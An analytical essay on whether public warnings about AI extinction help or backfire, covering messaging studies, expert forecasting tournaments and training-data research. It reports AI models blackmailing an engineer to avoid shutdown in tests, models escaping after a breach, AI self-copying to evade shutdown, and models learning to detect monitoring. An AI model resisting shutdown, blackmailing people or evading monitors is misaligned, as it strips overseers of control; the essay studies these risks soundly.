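Some campaigners conclude that they should talk about hope instead of fear. The best support for this comes from *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 ways to encourage public, political and financial action on climate change among 31,324 Americans. These kinds of action are closer to what AI campaigners want than planting trees is. The Stanford Daily summed up the result in its headline, *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026).

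This doesn't mean that warnings discourage people, because a frightening message can help even if a positive one helps more. Almost everyone in such a study has heard about the dangers of climate change for years, so hope may be what they were missing. Human extinction from AI is less familiar, and people who have never heard of the danger have no reason to be hopeful about a solution.

The health studies most strongly support messages that combine a threat with a remedy. In a separate analysis, Bigsby and Albarracín looked at 19 comparisons in which researchers had varied what the messages said about a remedy within the same experiment. Frightening messages that endorsed a remedy outperformed those that omitted it or cast doubt on it by 0.79 standard deviations, a large effect. The schoolchildren in Dawn Schell's study, whose lessons on nuclear war included things they could do for peace,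 also became more afraid and more confident.

The remedy has to be one that people believe can work. Environmental agencies and charities often tell people the size of their own carbon footprint, which gives them something to reduce. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that this feedback failed to change behaviour. Perhaps people can see that reducing their own footprint would make too little difference to matter, just as one person's refusal to use a chatbot would.

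Researchers could test whether warnings about AI lead to despair or to action by comparing four groups. One would read a warning about extinction, another would read about a policy that might prevent it, a third would read both, and the last would read neither. A month later, the researchers would ask everyone whether they thought effort was pointless, and check who had written to a politician or given money. If the warning alone made people more fatalistic and adding the policy removed that effect, Forlini was right to want Coxon to name something people could act on.

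Such a result would be a problem for researchers who warn of catastrophe but believe that no available policy would be enough to prevent it. Campaigners who think a treaty could work can say so, and will probably persuade more people. These researchers can't honestly promise that a policy will work, even if the promise would stop people from despairing, but they can say how sure they are and mention that other experts are more hopeful.

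## Does learning the arguments change experts' minds?

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to end humanity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the AI researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at practically zero. If debating extinction educates people, well-informed people who spend months explaining their reasons to each other should learn something from it that researchers can measure.

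### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people can make better predictions, tested this from June to October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The rest were "superforecasters", generalists who had done well in short-term forecasting contests.

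Forecasting tournaments normally reward people for being right, which works badly for extinction because anyone who bets that humanity will survive either wins or never has to pay. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also warned that forecasters get feedback on such questions very slowly. So the tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants also predicted each other's forecasts, and the organisers could check those predictions without waiting until 2100.

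Specialists and superforecasters began by forecasting alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the two groups then debated separately, before the organisers merged them for another round of debate and new forecasts.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of AI specialists or superforecasters. By the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

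Karger and colleagues suspect that participants mainly looked for evidence that they were already right, since a wrong forecast about 2100 was unlikely ever to embarrass them. They point out that people who thought AI very dangerous made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The overestimate is a mistake that a good debate ought to correct. But the extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks the danger will come from AI systems that nobody has built yet should expect little risk in the next few years and much more later in the century.

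The short-term forecasts provide a partial check on who was right. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

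The specialists clearly did better on AI. But they had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. FRI also found no relation between people's short-term accuracy and the long-term risk they predicted. So the results gave superforecasters good reason to expect faster AI progress, but not much reason to adopt the specialists' view of extinction.

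### Eight weeks on one disagreement

Scott Alexander suggested a simpler explanation for the stalemate. Perhaps many participants had never heard the arguments about AI before, and a few months was not enough time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

FRI's next project, in April and May 2023, was a better test of this. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking about only AI risk. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked a median of 80 hours, and the 11 worried participants, all specialists, worked a median of 31. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's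 fell from 25% to 20%.

Even that fall was not due entirely to argument. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

The project was much better at showing where the two groups disagreed. They had different expectations about:

- how soon AI will far surpass people in everything that matters
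- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The sceptics and the worried participants largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The two groups also gave similar odds that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable (30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group). But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

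Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, and the sceptics' figure of 0.12% did not mean they thought AI was harmless. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Two people who give very different probabilities can both want governments to reduce the risk.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if testers found this, and the worried group would become a little less worried if they didn't. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would on average narrow a typical pair's disagreement only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

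One reason is that the groups started with different views of how the world works. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and they wanted to see AI behave dangerously before believing a theory that it would. The worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

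Scholars who work with their opponents often report something similar. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of them said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". These scholars can sometimes run an experiment together to find out when each theory holds, but FRI's participants had no experiment that could show them what AI will do by 2100.

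### How much depends on the wording

Small changes in these estimates are hard to interpret anyway, because experts' answers depend on how researchers word the question. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers to three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Nobody saw more than one version:

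| Cause named in the question | Median estimate | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the researchers who read about loss of control gave higher estimates than those who read about AI advances in general, and the groups were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Naming a particular cause may have made disaster easier to imagine.

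Wording can also affect the estimates of people who reason well. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a die with one face that you know has a star and three more that might have one. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6. The answers differ because you don't know what is on three of the faces. Ignorance is also the main problem in estimating AI risk, so an expert may not have one settled number for a debate to change.

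Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme example, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. Some of the gap between 0.12% and 20% may exist because superforecasters are more used to very small probabilities. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because both groups answered the same question and then spent weeks discussing it.

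### Do experts worry more because they know more?

Field's survey seems to give the education argument more support. Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several terms from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The better the experts knew it, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical more because they don't know the research than because they disagree with it.

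The correlation was -0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the differences in opinion. We would also expect a correlation like this if worry led people to study the subject. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a safety fellowship. They know the vocabulary because they use it at work, and many presumably chose the work because they were already worried. Similarly, some readers study AI risk further because they already accept the basic argument. In both cases, knowledge and worry can go together even if learning changed nobody's mind.

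A sceptic could also reverse Field's reasoning and argue that the most concerned experts in the survey, who knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, may worry because they don't understand how AI systems work. That inference has the same flaw as Field's.

Field also ran an experiment that could have separated cause from effect. Participants each read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't cover existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings didn't clearly raise it more than the article did. Only 87 people got past this stage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

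The AI Impacts survey has the same problem with cause and effect. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median 9% chance of extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about the subject more because it already worries them. They also report that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10% chance, but this looks like an error, because the paper elsewhere gives that group's median for such an outcome as 5%.

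Kestin and Soares report that none of the ten self-described experts at Nate Soares's Harvard talk raised their estimate of the risk, and two lowered it. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Before the talk, people's estimates had no clear relation to how much they knew, which counts against the idea that knowledge steadily produces concern, although people who attend a talk on extinction are not typical.

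The experts may have heard the arguments before. A person who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't change their mind on hearing it again, so an unchanged forecast may mean that the expert learned from the argument years earlier.

### Where the disagreements begin

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong examined where people's reasons conflict when they argue about AI in public. They studied 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include prominent AI researchers and executives, and used several language models to break each guest's argument about AI into premises and label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value.

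They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that contradicted each other. Some contradictions would disappear if the pair settled another one first. The rest, which Koçak and colleagues call roots, are where a disagreement begins. These are the figures for existential risk, leaving out definitions, which played little part:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
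|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, though both treat extinction as unacceptable and they agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks junk. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and says that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. Telling either of them more about today's AI systems would probably not bring their views much closer.

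The study's podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them. The language models also had to fill in premises that guests left unstated, including more than 40% of the value judgements. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. That is reassuring, but the reviewers couldn't check what guests privately thought.

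Still, FRI's project reached a similar result by a very different method. Both studies suggest that experts disagree mostly about what AI will do and how people will respond, and less about values. This counts a little against the death culture charge, because if years of discussion had made some experts comfortable with extinction, we might expect more of their arguments to be about how bad it would be.

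### Clearer disagreement

A critic could take the stable forecasts as a sign that debate fails to teach. Estimates of 0.12% and 20% can't both be accurate, and weeks of careful discussion didn't help the participants find out which was further off. If people with this much time and skill couldn't find out, the public is unlikely to learn it from headlines.

But agreement is a poor measure of learning, since people can agree because they gave in to whoever sounded most confident. Disagreement can also make a group's combined forecast more accurate. The median forecast in FRI's tournament was considerably more accurate than a typical individual forecast, partly because people's errors cancelled out. If discussion had persuaded everyone to make the same error, the median would have lost that advantage.

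If education should leave people better able to explain a question, whatever they conclude, the eight-week project did fairly well. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments, and participants identified fairly precisely what they disagreed about. This supports the view that debate can clarify a disagreement without converting anyone. The evidence would be stronger if participants had also been tested on the opposing arguments on the first day, because some may have known them already. The tournament is weaker evidence for this view, because its most worried participants misjudged what everyone else thought.

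For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would more likely take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence than simply conform. If so, experts will learn more from new evidence about AI than from another round of the same arguments. The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 came fairly close to the real-world demonstrations the sceptics had wanted to see. FRI could learn a good deal by asking the same 22 people for their estimates again.

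## Can warnings bring the catastrophe nearer?

Public warnings about AI could change the risk they describe, even though experts who argue about AI for weeks rarely change each other's estimates of it. The people who run AI companies read these warnings and train their systems on text that contains them, whereas a forecast of an asteroid strike has no effect on the asteroid.

### Danger as advertising

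Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". In Jacobin, Seymour applies it to extinction warnings. A technology that could kill everyone must be extraordinarily powerful, so it looks worth a huge share of society's resources. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some of your work emails. He adds that AI companies have to persuade people to use an expensive and unpopular product.

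Seymour and Serazio both allow that the people giving the warnings may be sincere. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and Serazio thinks a warning can be both alarmist and a form of advertising, "intentional or not". Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, also believes that many of those giving warnings are sincere, but says that flashy alarmism might become "a kind of salesmanship". So the fact that Coxon gave up equity when he resigned does not answer this argument.

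The argument lacks evidence that anybody invested because of a warning. Serazio notes that hundreds of billions of dollars were invested in AI after the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* observes that companies were raising money at historic levels while sounding the alarm. But AI also improved greatly over those years, which is a more obvious reason to invest. A warning of extinction also gives investors reasons to stay away, because it invites regulation and lawsuits. Similarly, nuclear power companies don't attract money by describing meltdowns. Researchers could test the claim by showing professional investors the same company prospectus with and without a paragraph on extinction and asking how much they would invest.

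Ball's complaint about who gets the blame is better supported. News reports said the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, says the models got out because OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. Saying the models went rogue makes the product sound powerful and makes the company's poor security sound like something outside its control.

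### Fear and the founding of AI companies

There is much better evidence that fear of AI helped to create some of the companies now building it. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world, according to the email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. That November, according to messages OpenAI later published, Altman planned to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The two men announced OpenAI the next month.

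Musk told a similar story in April 2026, when his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission came to trial. Fortune (2026) reports that he told the jury AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI's origins to a quarrel in which Larry Page of Google had called him a "specieist". He had an obvious interest in persuading the jury that he had acted for humanity's sake. The 2015 emails are more convincing because Altman wrote them before the lawsuit, though he may have been telling a rich donor what he wanted to hear. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the judge, with the jury out of the room, remarked that Musk had since created a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks. Musk announced that company, xAI, four months after signing the letter that called for a pause.

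In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres extends the charge to the rest of the industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known person warning of extinction from AI, co-founded the Singularity Summit conference in 2006. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind, and Hassabis then raised $1.85 million from Peter Thiel, another of the summit's founders. Jaan Tallinn, who considers AI by far the biggest risk of this century, invested early in DeepMind and later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Torres thinks it plausible that there would be no race to build human-level AI without such people.

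That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Google and its competitors had plenty of commercial reasons to develop AI. At first, Yudkowsky also promoted the technology while warning about it. A mailing list he started in 2001 advertised discussion of "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the point at which AI begins to redesign itself. His later influence on Altman and Hassabis may owe as much to that enthusiasm as to his fears.

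Altman's email also shows that he proposed a new laboratory because he both feared AI and believed nobody could stop it. Somebody who thought AI was dangerous but stoppable would have had more reason to campaign against it. So despair and backfire can occur together, because a person can be fatalistic about a technology while being very confident that they can build it safely. When several people reason this way, they end up racing. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, explain that competing teams may divert effort from safety to stay ahead even when all of them understand the danger.

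### Warnings that led to precautions

David Krueger, one of the two researchers behind that account of racing, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it is "demonstrably false" to call the idea of human extinction a corporate publicity stunt. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he said the concerns go back decades, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. The sales-pitch argument also fits Hinton poorly, since, as Ball notes, he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

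These examples show that some people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Companies may still gain from their warnings, because a professor's warning can impress an investor as easily as an executive's. A better reply to Seymour and Serazio is that warnings can also lead to precautions.

The evidence from politics is modest. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. But the letter was only a request, and it followed the escape of OpenAI's models, which may have moved people more than any earlier warning had. California did pass a law in 2025, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it was weaker than the bill the governor vetoed the year before.

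Safety research offers a clearer example. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models from several companies, placed in a fictional office, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the company then overhauled its safety training. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on a few million words of conversations in which an AI advised users about ethical dilemmas. The model then behaved far better in the tests, although the AI in the conversations never faced a dilemma itself. The warning that prompted this work was about something a model had done, which engineers could reproduce and measure, so it gave them much more to work on than a bare statement that AI might kill everyone.

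### Crying wolf

Warnings could also do harm by failing to come true. Critch and Krueger describe several ways people might lose the ability to discuss existential risk from AI sensibly. If too many alarms prove unreasonable, the whole subject may start to seem inflammatory. The topic could become tied to a political party, as climate change has in the United States. Researchers might stop sharing findings they consider too dangerous to spread, or audiences might dismiss the danger because it sounds like a film.

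In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) argues that the first of these is already happening. He complains that technologists have warned of imminent and unimaginable risks for years, and none has arrived. His list of failures also includes Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would disappear within two years and Musk's prediction that a man would walk on Mars within ten. Those were promises, so they are better evidence of technologists' optimism than of the quality of their warnings. Jones says the public is growing suspicious, but he offers no data.

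The best data come from tornado warnings in the United States. About 75% of them are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties across the country and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. Other studies suggest that forecasters worry too much about this effect. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) call the existing research "incomplete and inconclusive", and their own survey suggests that trust in the National Weather Service is an important part of the explanation.

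LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, ran an experiment, which avoids some of the difficulty of comparing places that differ in many ways. People made repeated decisions based on weather forecasts, and false alarms made them less willing to follow the advice. They decided better when the forecast also gave the probability of bad weather. This partly supports researchers who say "10%" in public, provided they can explain where the number comes from.

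Tornado warnings differ from warnings about AI in two ways. A family that shelters in the basement for half an hour loses very little, so it makes sense to obey a tornado warning even if such warnings are wrong three times out of four. Pausing AI development would mean giving up far more, and people may be less forgiving if they come to think the pause was unnecessary. People also learn within the hour whether a tornado came, whereas most warnings about AI have no date and so can't be clearly proved wrong. Coxon's did mention the end of the decade, and if humanity survives to 2031, many of those who saw his post will remember it as a failed prediction, although he wrote only that AI "could" kill everyone.

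So far there is little sign that false alarms have worn out the American public. The share who name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction has kept rising since 2022, through the pause letter and many other warnings. Any loss of trust has been too small to offset whatever else is worrying people.

Staying quiet can also do harm. Critch and Krueger cite research suggesting that climate scientists understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist, and the public can't prepare for a danger if it never hears the real estimate. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) recommends openness as a way to limit scepticism. For AI, that would mean saying how uncertain forecasts are and admitting publicly when they fail.

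### What AI learns from text about dangerous AI

Large language models learn mostly by predicting huge amounts of text, in a stage called pretraining. Some of that text describes AI systems that lie to people or turn on them. If a model learns from it that AI behaves this way, it may do the same, and warnings about such behavior would then help cause it. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

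*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. The researchers compared four small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on the same kind of general web text. One model got the text unchanged. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The remaining two got the unchanged text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

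They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. One scenario, inspired by "AI 2027", asks an AI to design its successor, and it can make the new system loyal either to its developers' goals or secretly to its own. The artificial documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they show whether the lesson carried over to new situations. These are the shares of bad choices:

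| Training text | Questions with matching documents | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The harmful documents raised the rate by only 6 points on the questions they matched, and not at all on new ones. The positive documents had a far larger effect, which carried over to new questions. Removing discussion of AI also helped, but the filter took out almost a tenth of the training text, including ordinary articles and science fiction, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing arguments about extinction.

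After pretraining, companies train models further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests before releasing them. After a basic version of this training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the positive documents still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. However, bad examples added only near the end of pretraining could leave a lasting increase in bad choices.

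The experiment had other limits. The models were far less capable than the best ones, they chose between two written options rather than acting, and the researchers had the resources to train each version only once.

A larger test found an even smaller effect. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, using positive portrayals of AI in one run and negative ones in another, and then trained it to reason. On multiple-choice questions like the original ones, the two models differed in the expected direction, but by less. On more realistic tests, the difference mostly disappeared. The models did about equally well on five of seven sets of chat tests, and the one trained on negative portrayals did better on one of the other two. When the models carried out tasks as agents, their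 average scores were no different from those of a model trained on neither set.

Anthropic's work on blackmail by AI models is the best evidence on the other side. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that earlier safety training had covered conversations but not tasks in which the model acts on its own. They think that in those tasks the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned about fictional AI. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AI reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

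In public, Anthropic put this more simply, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (The Next Web, 2026). That may be right, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Good stories could have improved the model whatever had caused the blackmail. A direct test would be to retrain the model without the stories about evil AI and see whether it still resorted to blackmail.

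None of these experiments comes close to showing that public debate about extinction makes AI more dangerous. The suspected text is largely science fiction, and the artificial documents were written to resemble the test questions, unlike a newspaper article about Coxon. Companies can also fix the problem by choosing their models' training data. The positive documents depended on the debate, because many describe an AI that considers deceiving people and decides against it, and nobody could have written those without first discussing how an AI might deceive people.

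Tice and colleagues identify a narrower danger, which is that detailed descriptions of how researchers monitor a model's reasoning could help future models work out when they are being monitored. That is a reason to keep some technical details out of training data, and perhaps out of public reach, but not to stop discussing whether AI could cause extinction.

### When would a warning do more harm than good?

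Suppose that warnings really do attract money and rivals, but also make developers more careful. The overall risk is the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system multiplied by the chance of disaster if they do. All the figures here are invented:

| | Chance that somebody builds it | Chance of disaster if they do | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Warnings, with large gains in safety | 75% | 7% | 5.25% |
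| Warnings, at the break-even point | 75% | 8% | 6% |
| Warnings, with small gains in safety | 75% | 9% | 6.75% |

The warnings make it a quarter more likely that somebody builds the system, raising the chance from 60% to 75%. To be worth giving, they have to cut the chance that the system causes a disaster once built by at least a fifth, from 10% to 8%. At 8%, the overall risk is 6%, the same as without the warnings.

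If somebody is almost certain to build the system anyway, warnings can only slightly raise the chance that it gets built. Even if they raised it from 95% to 100%, cutting the chance of disaster once the system exists from 10% to 9.5% would offset the increase. So anyone who agrees with Altman that AI can't be stopped should worry less about whether warnings cause it to be built and more about whether they speed it up. Building the system five years earlier leaves five fewer years for safety research, which raises the chance of disaster once it exists. Lost public trust and models that imitate fictional villains would raise that chance too.

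Nobody has measured any of these effects well enough to fill in the table with real figures. But warnings don't have to involve this trade-off. If people hear that a system is dangerous and also that governments could stop companies from building it, fewer companies may try and those that do may take more care, so both chances would fall.
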